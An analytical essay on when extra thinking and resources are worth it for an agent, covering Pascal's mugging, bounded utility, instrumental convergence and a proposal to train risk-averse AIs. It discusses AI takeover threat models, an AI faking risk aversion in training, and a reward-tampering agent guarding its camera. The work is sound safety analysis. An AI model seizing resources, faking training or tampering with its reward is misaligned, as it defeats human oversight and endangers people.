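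In one question from the first row, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and students have to work out the price of the ball. Many people answer 10, but checking that answer gives a total of 120. A student who doesn't know how to combine a test result with the rarity of a disease can't check an answer so easily. Enke and colleagues suggest that the harder puzzles require the right way of looking at the problem, which extra effort does not easily produce. The students' confidence barely rose with the bonus, perhaps because they realized that more effort wouldn't help much, or because they were overconfident from the start.

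Across the puzzles, an extra minute was associated with about one percentage point more correct answers. The experimenters paid for one of two questions, so at the large bonus that point was worth about 65 cents to students who typically spent about $100 a month. If the extra minute caused the improvement, many students stopped too early. But students who are good at such puzzles may be more willing to spend time on them.

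Economists had expected larger improvements. The researchers asked 68 forecasters, mostly professional experimental economists, to predict the results. On average, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25% over no bonus, and the large bonus to improve it by another 25% over the small one.

These were short puzzles, and the results may not carry over to decisions that people can discuss with others or study for weeks. But they show that raising the stakes a hundredfold can make people think more without improving many of their decisions.

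### Astronomical stakes and tiny probabilities

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. If the estimate has a 1% chance of being right, an action that lowers the risk of losing that future by one part in 10^20 saves 10^30 lives on average.

Even stakes of this size need not justify an astronomical amount of thinking. Suppose an agent with 10^52 lives at stake must choose between two options, and each computation uses resources that could have saved one life. If each computation gives an independent reading with 80% accuracy, the agent should stop after 513. If the failure rate after n computations is instead n^(−0.5), it should continue for about 3 × 10^34. The way the failure rate falls with more computation matters far more here than it did at $1,000.

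Very large stakes can also come with very small probabilities. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will deliver. The offer is therefore worth 100 expected days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal had thought the chance was smaller, the mugger could have promised more days.

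Pascal would gain little from investigating the mugger first, because he already intends to pay. He would almost certainly learn that the offer was false and keep his wallet, which would save him one happy day. If the offer turned out to be real, he would pay as planned. Perfect information is therefore worth at most one day to him, however much the mugger promises. A computation that raised his chance of collecting the reward would be far more valuable. Doubling that chance would be worth 100 days.

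If the stakes are infinite, any computation that improves the chance of success by a fixed amount, however small, is worth doing if it uses finite resources. The engineer would then have no best plan. Two more readings would always be better, but if she kept taking readings forever, she would never repair a pump.

Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* examines a rule for such cases, under which the agent first maximises the probability of an infinite good minus the probability of an infinite bad, and uses finite values only to break ties. The engineer would then ignore the price of her readings, but infinite stakes remove the stopping point only when thinking doesn't endanger the infinite reward. If every minute also carried a 0.5% risk of losing that reward, she would again stop after nine.

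Bostrom's main objection to the rule is that it is fanatical. It would require an agent to destroy a million human species to raise the probability of an infinite good by 1 in 10 quadrillion. A defender might reply that far-fetched scenarios cancel out, because for each one in which an act brings infinite good, there is an equally likely one in which it brings infinite harm. Bostrom answers that the cancellation would have to be exact, and an agent's probabilities, which depend on hunches and loose analogies, would almost never balance perfectly. An agent that followed the rule would therefore have reason to keep examining bizarre scenarios, because the slightest shift in their probabilities would outweigh every ordinary concern.

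Expected utility can be infinite even when every possible outcome has finite utility. In the St Petersburg gamble, an agent has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible outcome adds one unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. In the standard theory, a 50% chance of playing this gamble also has infinite expected utility, so the gain from a computation that raises the chance to 100% is undefined.

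*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) avoids this by using infinite numbers of different sizes, so that a 50% chance at the gamble is worth half as much as the gamble. The gain from the computation then has a definite size, but it is still infinite, so it exceeds any finite cost.

The problem is more general for an agent that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that if such an agent has a computable utility function, its expected utilities converge to finite values only if that function is bounded. Otherwise, utility grows faster across some hypotheses than their probability shrinks. Infinitely many of these hypotheses each change the sum by at least one unit, so the sum never converges. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) proves a related result for an agent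 that has already acted and made observations. If its utility has no computable upper limit, its expected utility is still either infinite or undefined. The value of a computation is the difference between two expected utilities, so it isn't well defined for such an agent.

### Capping utility or ignoring small chances

One solution is to give utility an upper limit. If nothing could be worth more to the engineer than $1 billion, no promise could justify more than 67 readings at $5 each. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) examine the drawbacks of this solution in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.998, and so on. Each exchange seems worth making, but after 50,000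 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living another day.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value risky options must have one of three features. It can be reckless, meaning that it is worth giving up something certain for a minute chance of something enormous. It can be timid, meaning that at some point no increase in the reward makes up for a slight loss of probability. Or it can allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

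A theory with bounded utility is timid, and it can lead to strange choices. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life bring someone very close to the upper limit of utility, and a coin toss decides whether they get that life or an hour of misery. They would refuse to raise the prize to 10^80 years if doing so made the misery last one second longer. In another example, the people of a utopia believe that their past was as happy as their present, but according to a few conspiracy theories it was not. If the people are right, the world is already close to the limit, and even benefits to everyone alive add almost nothing. It can therefore be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy theories are true. By the same reasoning, the utopia's planners should devote much of their thinking to theories they consider almost certainly false.

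Another solution is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. The simple version gives different results depending on how finely the agent describes the outcomes. Ten happy years could unfold in countless ways, each with a negligible probability, and an agent that ignored them all would see no value in the ten years. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a version that ignores only the best and worst extremes of the possible outcomes, except to break ties.

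If the engineer ignored any chance of failure below 1 in 100,000, she would never take more than 41 readings. With $1 billion at stake, her expected loss would then be about $8,400, and she would refuse to spend another $130 to reduce it to $20. If engineers at 100,000 plants did the same, they could expect about 0.8 wrong repairs in total, each costing $1 billion.

*Exceeding Expectations* proposes a different standard, stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a better chance of reaching some level. Keeping the wallet makes it more likely that Pascal loses nothing, while paying makes an enormous reward more likely, so neither option dominates the other. By itself, the standard lets Pascal either refuse the mugger or pay him.

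An agent could also accept recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under weak assumptions, a reckless agent must value any chance, however small, of an infinite reward above every finite reward. It must also value the St Petersburg gamble above each of the gamble's possible results, so it would give up whatever it had just won to play again.

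## Does a goal without an upper limit keep extra computation worthwhile?

An agent with an *unbounded goal*, such as making as many paperclips as possible, can always do better, so it seems always to have a use for better plans and for more resources to plan with. Bostrom (2012) gives the best-known argument of this kind in *The Superintelligent Will*. He expects intelligent agents to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims help with almost any final goal, which he calls the *instrumental convergence thesis*. His list includes survival, better thinking, better technology and more resources. It builds on earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro, who called such tendencies the "basic drives" of AI systems. With mature technology, an agent could turn almost any matter and energy into whatever it wanted, including computers that ran its mind faster and for longer.

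Bostrom thinks the value of more thinking depends on an agent's goals and situation. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, and an agent with reliable advisers may need little of its own. An agent can also stop needing some of its intelligence. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock to settle on and then digests part of its own brain. He expects better thinking to be extremely valuable in at least one special case, where the agent's goals are "fairly unbounded" and it could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes. Even then, an agent that wants paperclips cannot make them from the resources it uses for thinking.

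### Thinking competes with producing

Suppose the agent has R units of resources. It spends C of them on thinking and turns the rest into paperclips. Let a(C) be its efficiency, the number of paperclips it gets from each unit after thinking that much. Its output is

(R − C) × a(C)

One more unit of thinking raises the yield of every unit the agent has left, but it costs the paperclips that this unit would have made. Further thinking stops paying when the two are equal, which happens when

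C / R = e / (1 + e)

where e is the percentage by which efficiency rises when thinking rises by 1%. The share of resources that goes to thinking therefore depends on how much thinking improves the agent's work.

For example, suppose that even a perfect plan gets only one paperclip out of each unit of resources, and that efficiency is a(C) = 1 − 1/C. Ten units of thinking then give 90% efficiency, and 100 units give 99%. Output is largest when C is the square root of R. If efficiency instead has no ceiling and equals C^b, the best share of resources to spend on thinking is b/(1 + b), however much the agent has. With b = 0.1, each doubling of thinking raises efficiency by about 7%, and the best share is about 9%. The table adds a case in which the gap to perfect efficiency shrinks by a fifth with each unit of thinking, roughly as the engineer's chance of repairing the wrong pump shrank with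 each reading.

| Resources | Best amount of thinking if efficiency is 1 − 0.8^C | If efficiency is 1 − 1/C | If efficiency is C^0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 (14%) | 10 (10%) | 9 (9%) |
| 10,000 | 35 (0.35%) | 100 (1%) | 909 (9%) |
| 1 million | 55 (0.006%) | 1,000 (0.1%) | 90,909 (9%) |
| 1 trillion | 117 (almost 0%) | 1 million (0.0001%) | 91 billion (9%) |

The goal is the same in all three columns, and in each one an agent with more resources thinks more. However, an agent with a trillion units should use 117 of them for thinking in one column and 91 billion in another. The unbounded goal keeps the agent's demand for resources up, but the returns to thinking determine how much of them goes to computation.

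The gross gain from another unit of thinking is always positive here, because efficiency never stops rising, but the net gain can be negative. In the middle case, an agent with a million units that used 2,000 for thinking instead of 1,000 would have a slightly better plan but make 500 fewer paperclips.

The constant share in the last column can't continue forever, since there is a limit to how many paperclips the agent can make from a kilogram of steel. As the agent gets close to that limit, the share it should spend on thinking falls towards zero. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls the remaining room for improvement "headroom" and points out that it varies between tasks. For example, people may already get 95% of the possible value out of the design of a fork. She guesses that many important tasks have a lot of headroom, but considers the question open.

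An agent should think more than the square root suggests if one plan can't serve all its resources. For example, if it divided a million units among 100 workshops that each needed a different plan, it should spend 100 units on planning for each workshop, or 10,000 in total instead of 1,000. An agent that keeps expanding into unfamiliar places may therefore keep spending a steady share of its resources on thinking, even if each plan soon becomes nearly perfect.

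Competition can have a similar effect. Grace notes that when success depends on beating an opponent, better performance can stay valuable for as long as the opponent keeps catching up. Suppose two firms compete for a contract worth $1 million, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending on analysis. Each should spend $250,000, or $500,000 if the contract were worth $2 million. In both cases, the firms together spend half the contract's value on analysis, and each still wins half the time, as it would if they had agreed to spend almost nothing.

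A deadline limits thinking even when the goal has no highest score. The model also works if R is the number of minutes left. If efficiency is 1 − 1/C, an agent that wants to make as many paperclips as it can in 100 minutes should spend ten of those minutes planning. It has no use for a faster computer that would take two hours to arrive. Similarly, as Grace says, someone who cares mainly about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess.

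Bostrom imagines an agent that calculates the decimals of pi. It would put nearly all its resources into computers, but most of them would be producing digits rather than helping the agent decide what to do. We therefore couldn't infer much about the value of further thinking from the agent's demand for hardware.

### Acquiring resources to think with

Thinking and producing may not have to compete for resources if the agent can get more from elsewhere. Bostrom considers a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still harvest distant matter to build computers that work out how to use the planet better. He suggests that this could continue indefinitely despite steeply falling returns, because a single self-copying probe could start colonizing much of the observable universe. After the launch, each further acquisition would use less and less of the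 agent's existing resources.

The gain from extra computation might be small. Suppose the planet in the model has a million units of resources and efficiency is again 1 − 1/C. If the agent has to think with its own resources, it does best by spending 1,000 units on thinking, which lets it make 998,001 paperclips. With unlimited free computers in space, it could use the whole planet for production at almost perfect efficiency, but it would still make no more than a million. The free computers therefore add at most 1,999 paperclips, an improvement of 0.2%.

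That may be enough to justify using 100 units to launch a probe. But a 1 in 400 chance that the expansion would lead a rival to destroy the planet would outweigh the entire gain. Bostrom similarly thinks the argument is strongest for an agent with no serious rivals, and says the possibility of other powerful agents complicates it in ways nobody fully understands.

Impatience doesn't necessarily stop the expansion. An agent may care less about events the further they lie in the future, so paperclips made in 100 million years have almost no value to it today. But Bostrom points out that the resources it would spend then on another probe also have almost no value to it today. If the agent discounts both at the same rate, a launch that would be worthwhile now will also be worthwhile then.

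### How quickly an extra unit loses its value

An agent can always prefer more resources and still care less and less about each additional unit. How quickly the value of an additional unit falls, if it falls at all, depends on the agent's utility function. An agent with linear utility values every dollar equally, while one with logarithmic utility values every doubling equally, so going from $1 million to $2 million adds as much as going from $1 to $2. Neither function has an upper limit. A bounded utility function may approach its limit slowly or quickly.

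For four functions of wealth w, the table shows the value of one more dollar as a fraction of its value when the agent had $100.

| Wealth | Linear: w | Logarithmic: ln w | Bounded, slow: w/(w + 100) | Bounded, fast: 1 − e^(−0.01w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| $10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | about 10^−43 |
| $1 million | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00000004 | below 10^−4,000 |
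| Stopping point with a small fixed cost | None | $100,000 | About $6,200 | About $790 |

In the last row, the effort of earning each dollar reduces the agent's utility by a thousandth of what an extra dollar added when it had $100. The agent with logarithmic utility stops at $100,000, although its utility has no upper limit. A goal without an upper limit therefore isn't enough to keep an agent acquiring resources. The next unit must also add more utility than the effort of acquiring it takes away.

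Even the agent in the last column has no stopping point if effort doesn't lower its utility, because another dollar always adds some utility. The shape of the utility function also doesn't affect how an agent divides a fixed stock of resources between thinking and producing, provided that its utility depends only on the number of paperclips and it knows how efficient each plan will be. All four functions rise with every paperclip, so all four agents choose the plan that makes the most. With a million units and efficiency of 1 − 1/C, each of them spends 1,000 units on thinking. The agents choose differently when they also value something other than paperclips, or when they have to take a risk.

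### One insatiable preference among many

Most agents want more than one thing, and some of their wants are easy to satisfy. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that one open-ended preference is enough to make an agent insatiable overall. People want oxygen, but not an ever-growing stockpile of it. They may also want to make the world better, and that preference has no obvious end. Similarly, an AI could have many preferences that a single power station would satisfy and one that it could never fully satisfy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would then prefer to spend all the remaining resources of the universe on that one. A goal that the AI could never be certain it had achieved, or something it wanted to defend forever, would have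 the same effect.

They add that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely at least one is insatiable. If an AI had 100 preferences, each with an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one was insatiable would be 99.4%.

An agent can spend most of its resources on an insatiable preference even if that preference is weak. Suppose it gets utility of 1 − e^(−0.01x) from spending x units on a satiable preference, and 10^−8 from each unit it spends on an insatiable one. The first unit spent on the satiable preference adds a million times as much utility as a unit spent on the insatiable one. But after about 1,380 units, another unit spent there adds less than 10^−8, so the agent spends the rest on the insatiable preference. If it has a million units, the insatiable preference gets 99.9% of them but provides only about 1% of the agent's total utility.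 Making that preference a thousand times weaker would reduce its allocation by only about 700 units.

The weight matters much more when the agent must risk something to get more resources. Suppose it has satisfied the first preference and could try to seize another million units, but would lose everything if it failed. The extra units are worth 0.01 to it and what it already has is worth about 1, so it should try only if the chance of failure is below about 1%. A billion units would be worth 10, so it should try to seize them even with a 90% chance of failure. An insatiable preference with a tiny weight can thus outweigh everything else the agent wants if the possible gain is large enough, as the promised reward does in Pascal's mugging.

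This happens because the insatiable preference is linear. Suppose its utility were instead 10^−8 × ln(1 + y), where y is the number of units the agent spends on it. This preference is also insatiable, but even 10^50 units would be worth about a millionth of what the agent already has. The agent should not try to get them if trying carried a 1 in 500,000 chance of losing everything. One preference without an upper limit is therefore enough to create a use for spare resources, but whether it also makes the agent take risks to acquire more depends on its weight and shape.

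Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an advanced AI would lose little by leaving people and their planet alone, but that it would still need a reason to accept the loss. They compare this to people destroying chimpanzees' habitat without wishing them harm, because people want the land and wood as well as everything they already have. How strong a reason the AI would need again depends on the shape of its utility. If it had resources equal to 10^20 planets and logarithmic utility, giving up one planet would lower its utility by about 10^−20 units, so the slightest concern for the inhabitants could be enough. With linear utility, it would lose a whole planet's worth of paperclips, however many other planets it had.

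A satiable AI might still be harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it might need a whole galaxy to be satisfied, or might see people as a threat to what it already had.

### Training AIs to value extra resources less

If the shape of an AI's utility function matters this much, developers might try to choose it. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that developers train AI systems to treat resources, including money and computing power, as having diminishing marginal utility. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100, whatever it ultimately planned to use the money for.

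The aim is to make it cheap to pay AIs to cooperate. Suppose a developer has accidentally trained an AI to care only about paperclips, and it thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If its utility is linear in resources, the developer would have to offer it more than half the universe to prevent it from trying. Thornley and MacAskill recommend the function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α (alpha) sets how risk-averse it is. The fast bounded function in the earlier table is the case α = 0.01. With this value, even the whole universe is worth no more than 1 to the AI. Suppose it thinks there is a 51% chance that the developer will really pay. It then prefers cooperation if

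0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

where x is the payment. An offer of $394 is enough, which works out at about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10% a year. An AI with α = 0.000001 would want $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, and Thornley and MacAskill consider even that affordable for an extremely capable system.

Logarithmic utility would not give the same guarantee, because some prize would always be large enough to tempt the AI. But that prize might be impossibly large. Suppose an AI with logarithmic utility has $1,000, and an attempted takeover has a 1% chance of success and would leave it with $100 if it failed. The attempt would be worthwhile only for a prize of more than $10^102. With a 50% chance of success, the prize would only have to exceed $10,000. Thornley and MacAskill prefer their function partly because it has an upper limit and partly because an AI that follows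 it accepts the same gambles whether it has $1 or $1 million. An AI with logarithmic utility becomes more willing to bet a given sum as it gets richer.

The proposal would make an AI less willing to take risks to obtain more computing power, but it would not necessarily make the AI think less about its work. Thornley and MacAskill point out that diminishing marginal utility doesn't imply diminishing motivation, because a utility function of this kind only describes how an agent chooses between gambles. People tend to work less hard for another dollar when they are rich because they dislike the effort, and developers may be able to avoid giving an AI that dislike. The AI would still take resources if it could get them without risking or giving up anything. If it already had $1,000 and was certain that an attempted takeover would succeed, it would still gain slightly from trying, so the proposal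 is meant for AIs that think they might fail.

### Threats and outside offers

If a developer can influence an AI with $394, someone else might be able to do the same. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a risk-averse AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. An AI that sees a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developer would refuse a 50% chance of the whole universe from an outsider. The developer can build a record of keeping its promises, while an apparent offer from an outsider might be a test. However, the same reasoning would lead the AI to work for an outsider it trusted more than its developer.

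Threats are harder to deal with, because the recommended function has no lower limit. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. Its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. Its utility can never exceed 1, but 2,000 red paperclips would lower it to about −485 million. A computation that removed a 1 in 100 million chance of this disaster would therefore be worth almost five times as much to the AI as an unlimited supply of blue paperclips. So an AI trained to care little about extra resources could still demand a great deal of computation to prevent disasters, and a threat to cause one could strongly influence it.

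Thornley and MacAskill answer a related worry, that such an AI would try to take over to prevent disasters. They argue that reducing the damage from a disaster is worth almost as much to the AI as preventing the disaster. If each dollar can prevent one red paperclip, spending $394 undoes about 98% of the loss of utility. In their example, an AI that rebels faces a 10% chance of a disaster it can do nothing about. If it cooperates, the chance of such a disaster is 9.8%, and there is a further 10.2% chance of one it can use its pay to reduce. The AI cooperates, even though a disaster is then twice as likely overall.

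The same answer helps with threats only if the AI still receives its pay after the threat is carried out and can spend it usefully. If someone threatened to make the red paperclips and then destroy everything that could remove them, the AI would have no way to reduce the damage. The developer would then have to convince the AI that giving in would not make the disaster less likely.

### Would the training hold?

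Developers can easily check whether an AI chooses correctly between two small gambles by calculating which has the higher expected utility, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AIs on prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes of up to $100,000. They report that in early experiments with language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. Those models chose between gambles that researchers described to them, so an AI with a real opportunity to take over might behave differently.

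A weak insatiable preference shows why tests with small prizes can't settle the question. Suppose that after training, an AI's utility is

1 − e^(−0.01w) + 10^−12 × w

The last term adds only a ten-millionth to the value of a $100,000 prize, so it would change the AI's choice only when two gambles were otherwise almost exactly equal. For a prize of $10^15, the last term is worth 1,000, while a modest payment is never worth much more than 1. An AI with this utility function would pass nearly any practical test and then gamble on a takeover with a 1% chance of success.

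An AI that already had its own goals and understood that it was in training might also fake risk aversion until its developers put it to use. Thornley and MacAskill accept this possibility, but hope that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it is capable of such deception. They cite an experiment in which 32 training examples were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. They also note that the AI doesn't need to follow their formula exactly, as long as it prefers the payments on offer to the opportunities for takeover that arise. They therefore recommend the training as a safeguard in addition to giving AIs the right goals.

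### Do goals give a reason to seek resources at all?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin questions the first step of Bostrom's argument, the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources "promotes" almost any goal. Sharadin asks what "promotes" means. One natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison, and doing nothing doesn't always work as the baseline. If a job applicant will get the job only by not contacting the university, doing nothing promotes the goal, yet it can't be more likely to succeed than itself.

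Sharadin's solution is to always compare one action with another. Acquiring extreme resources instead of none would promote almost any goal, but he sees little danger in that, because an agent will rarely have only those two options. Acquiring extreme resources instead of moderate ones would be dangerous, but it doesn't promote every goal. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is just as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million.

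Another answer he considers is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the agent wants. Acquiring resources doesn't do this by itself. If an agent wants to count the grains of sand on a beach, buying a warehouse full of computers doesn't increase the number of grains it has counted.

The net gain from a computation already reflects Sharadin's comparison between actions, so the paperclip maker with a million units stops thinking after using 1,000 of them. The gum example also shows that Bostrom's conclusion can't hold for every goal, unless the buyer keeps using resources to make sure the purchase succeeded.

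The example doesn't apply to unbounded goals, however, and Sharadin gives two replies about those. First, Bostrom hasn't shown that most superintelligent agents would have such goals. This weakens a prediction about AI in general, but not a claim about agents that do have them. Second, having extreme resources is different from trying to get them. Trying is harder than settling for a moderate amount, and failure may be more damaging. An agent might therefore do better to aim for less, even if having more would always be useful to it.

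Whether a goal without an upper limit keeps extra computation worthwhile depends on the shape of its utility function. Suppose an agent can try for a million units with a 40% chance of success or for 1,000 units with a 99% chance, and failure leaves it with one unit in either case. If its utility is linear, the larger attempt has an expected utility of about 400,000 and the smaller one about 990, so the agent should try for the million. It should try for the 1,000 if its utility is logarithmic, because the expected utilities are then 5.5 for the larger attempt and 6.8 for the smaller one.

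## Can leftover doubt keep a finite goal from ever being finished?

A goal with an upper limit may not give an agent a place to stop, because the agent may never be certain that it has reached the limit. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it still sees a small chance that it miscounted, or that it hallucinated the whole job. If nothing else matters to it, building more computers to check, and more factories to build those computers, looks better than stopping.

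An agent's *residual doubt* is the probability of failure that remains after all its checks so far. Bostrom used the idea in 2012 in his example of an AI that makes 32 paperclips, tests them, corrects any fault and tests them again. He accepted that the benefit of each further test would fall steeply. He claimed only that an agent would keep testing if testing had no relevant downside and no other action had a higher expected utility.

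In Yudkowsky's version, an AI has to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so it prefers a plan with a 99.99% chance of success to one with a 99.9% chance. Yudkowsky writes that such an agent would use all the energy in the universe if, for every plan, there is a better one that takes one more erg, a tiny unit of energy. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses the example of an enchanted broom that has to fill a cauldron with water. Even when the broom is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to become slightly surer.

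The one-more-erg condition already accounts for resource use and risk, because a plan that used too many resources or carried too much risk would not be better. A finite goal satisfies the condition only if another check always brings a net gain.

### What a check adds

If success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, expected utility is

1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure) = P(success)

The agent therefore ranks plans by their chance of success alone. A plan that raises this chance by a trillionth ranks above one that leaves it unchanged.

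Checking gives the paperclip AI more information about whether it has succeeded, but doesn't by itself raise the chance that it has. Suppose the AI puts the chance that it failed at one in a million, and a check would reveal half of all possible faults. The check will almost certainly find nothing, and the AI's confidence that it succeeded will rise from 0.999999 to about 0.9999995. But there is a 0.0000005 chance that the check will find a fault, and then the AI's confidence will fall to zero. Averaged over both results, the probability of success is still 0.999999.

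The gain comes from repairing what the check finds. If d is the residual doubt, the net gain from a check is

d × s − (1 − d) × h − k

where s is the chance that the check reveals an existing fault and the agent repairs it, h is the chance that it leads the agent to spoil a correct result, and k is the cost and risk of checking, on the same scale of utility. When h and k are zero, a check that reveals half the faults is worth 0.0000005 to the AI.

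Some errors can't be fixed. If the AI has made 1,000,001 paperclips instead of a million, melting one down doesn't change how many it made. A check that could only reveal such an error is useless, because the result wouldn't change what the AI does.

For some goals, making a spare is more effective than checking. If each car has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly painted, painting two cars cuts the chance that none is pink to one in a million, and painting three cuts it to one in a billion. This is why Yudkowsky's AI might fill the universe with pink cars. Bostrom's AI can't use spares because its goal is an exact number of paperclips, and an extra one would make the total wrong.

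All the checks the paperclip AI could ever make are together worth at most 0.000001, because even perfect information can't remove more doubt than there is. That may still be enough to justify using all of the AI's resources if it has no other use for them.

### Finishing a goal and guarding it

An agent may doubt that it has achieved its goal, or fear that someone will undo its work. Yudkowsky and Soares mention both in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, their 2025 restatement of the argument. An AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could spend extra energy making sure the car was red, and could build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. They add that an AI with something to protect might prepare for aliens who could arrive millions of years from now.

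Protecting an outcome can justify far more effort than checking that it happened. Halving a one-in-a-million doubt about a past event gains only 0.0000005 in probability. Now suppose an AI wants a car that is certainly red to stay red for a million years, and the car has a one-in-a-million chance of being repainted each year. The chance of success is about 37%. Halving the annual risk raises it to about 61%, a gain almost half a million times as large.

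If the AI wants the car to stay red forever, no fixed level of protection is enough, because with any constant annual risk, however small, somebody will almost certainly repaint the car eventually. The AI has to keep reducing the risk fast enough that the total over all time stays small. For example, if the risk is 1 in 1,000 in the first century and halves every century after that, the total never exceeds 2 in 1,000. The AI therefore has work to do for as long as it can reduce the risk, though much of that work may be building walls rather than thinking.

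*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that bring it a numerical reward. An article in The Conversation explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward.

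The agent can't tell from its past rewards whether reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees, because the two have always matched. It can find out by putting paper showing a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so the agent concludes that reward depends on the number the camera sees. From then on it tries to make sure that the camera always sees a 1. More energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person will damage the camera, so the agent competes with people for all the energy on Earth.

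This agent's main problem is guarding its reward. It can easily see that its reward is 1 today, but it also wants a 1 every day after that. The argument assumes that the agent considers both explanations of its reward plausible, can test them without risking much reward, and can gain enough power to defeat people. If a fight with people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending with a broken camera, the agent should start one only if the energy it won would reduce the danger to the camera by more than 1 in 1,000.

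An agent that guards something indefinitely must also keep caring about it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that rational choices for an agent with randomly chosen desires are biased towards keeping those desires, which would help the agent keep guarding. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an agent could drop the goal of guarding the car without being irrational.

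### Doubts that checking can't reduce

A check is useful only if its result depends on whether the agent has succeeded. Suppose nine tenths of the paperclip AI's one-in-a-million doubt comes from possible miscounting, and one tenth from the possibility that it has misunderstood what counts as a paperclip. If each recount halves the doubt about miscounting, ten recounts reduce that part to less than one in a billion. The total doubt is still slightly more than one in ten million, because every recount relies on the same definition of a paperclip. Language models that answer a question many times can repeat the same mistake for a similar reason. The paperclip AI would do better to stop counting and find out what its designers meant.

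Hallucination is harder to rule out, because an AI that hallucinated its paperclips might also hallucinate the recount. If everything would look the same whether or not the paperclips existed, no result could change how likely the AI thinks it is that they exist, and a check would have no value even if it used no resources. The same is true of some doubts about whether the AI lives in a computer simulation, a possibility Bostrom thinks a superintelligent agent may take seriously.

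A doubt that no check can reduce gives the agent no reason to keep checking. The agent stays busy only if there is always some doubt that it can reduce but not eliminate. But an agent can rarely be certain that a doubt can't be reduced. If the paperclip AI sees a one-in-a-billion chance that some future test could expose a hallucination, looking for that test has a tiny positive value, and an agent with nothing else to do would look for it.

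A single check can also be too weak to change a decision, as one reading was for the engineer who was 95% sure which pump had failed. Suppose each recount has an independent 99.9% chance of correctly reporting whether the total is right. After one report of a mistake, the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 that the AI has made exactly a million, so it shouldn't act on that report alone. It should make another paperclip only after three recounts all report a shortage.

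A program's arithmetic may also run out of precision. Programs commonly store numbers in 64 bits, and the usual format rounds any probability closer to 1 than about 0.00000000000000006 to exactly 1. If each check halved a one-in-a-million doubt, the recorded probability of success would reach 1 after 35 checks. A program that ranked plans by that number would then rank checking and stopping equally. This limit comes from how the program stores the probability, and a program that stored the probability of failure instead could continue for hundreds more checks.

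### What checking costs the agent

Like Sharadin, Gallow warns against assuming that an agent will pursue everything that would be useful to it. For example, he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

He points out that a cost is something an agent doesn't want. For an AI that cares only about making one million paperclips, neither an electricity bill nor the loss of a forest is a cost. Energy matters to the AI only if it needs it to make the paperclips or to check that it has made them.

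If each check uses up even a tiny amount of value, the AI soon stops checking. The table assumes that the AI begins with a one-in-a-million doubt, that each check finds half of the remaining faults, and that the AI can repair every fault it finds. The first column gives the amount each check uses up, as a fraction of the value of success.

| Cost of each check | Checks worth making | Residual doubt when the AI stops |
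|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 3 | 1 in 8 million |
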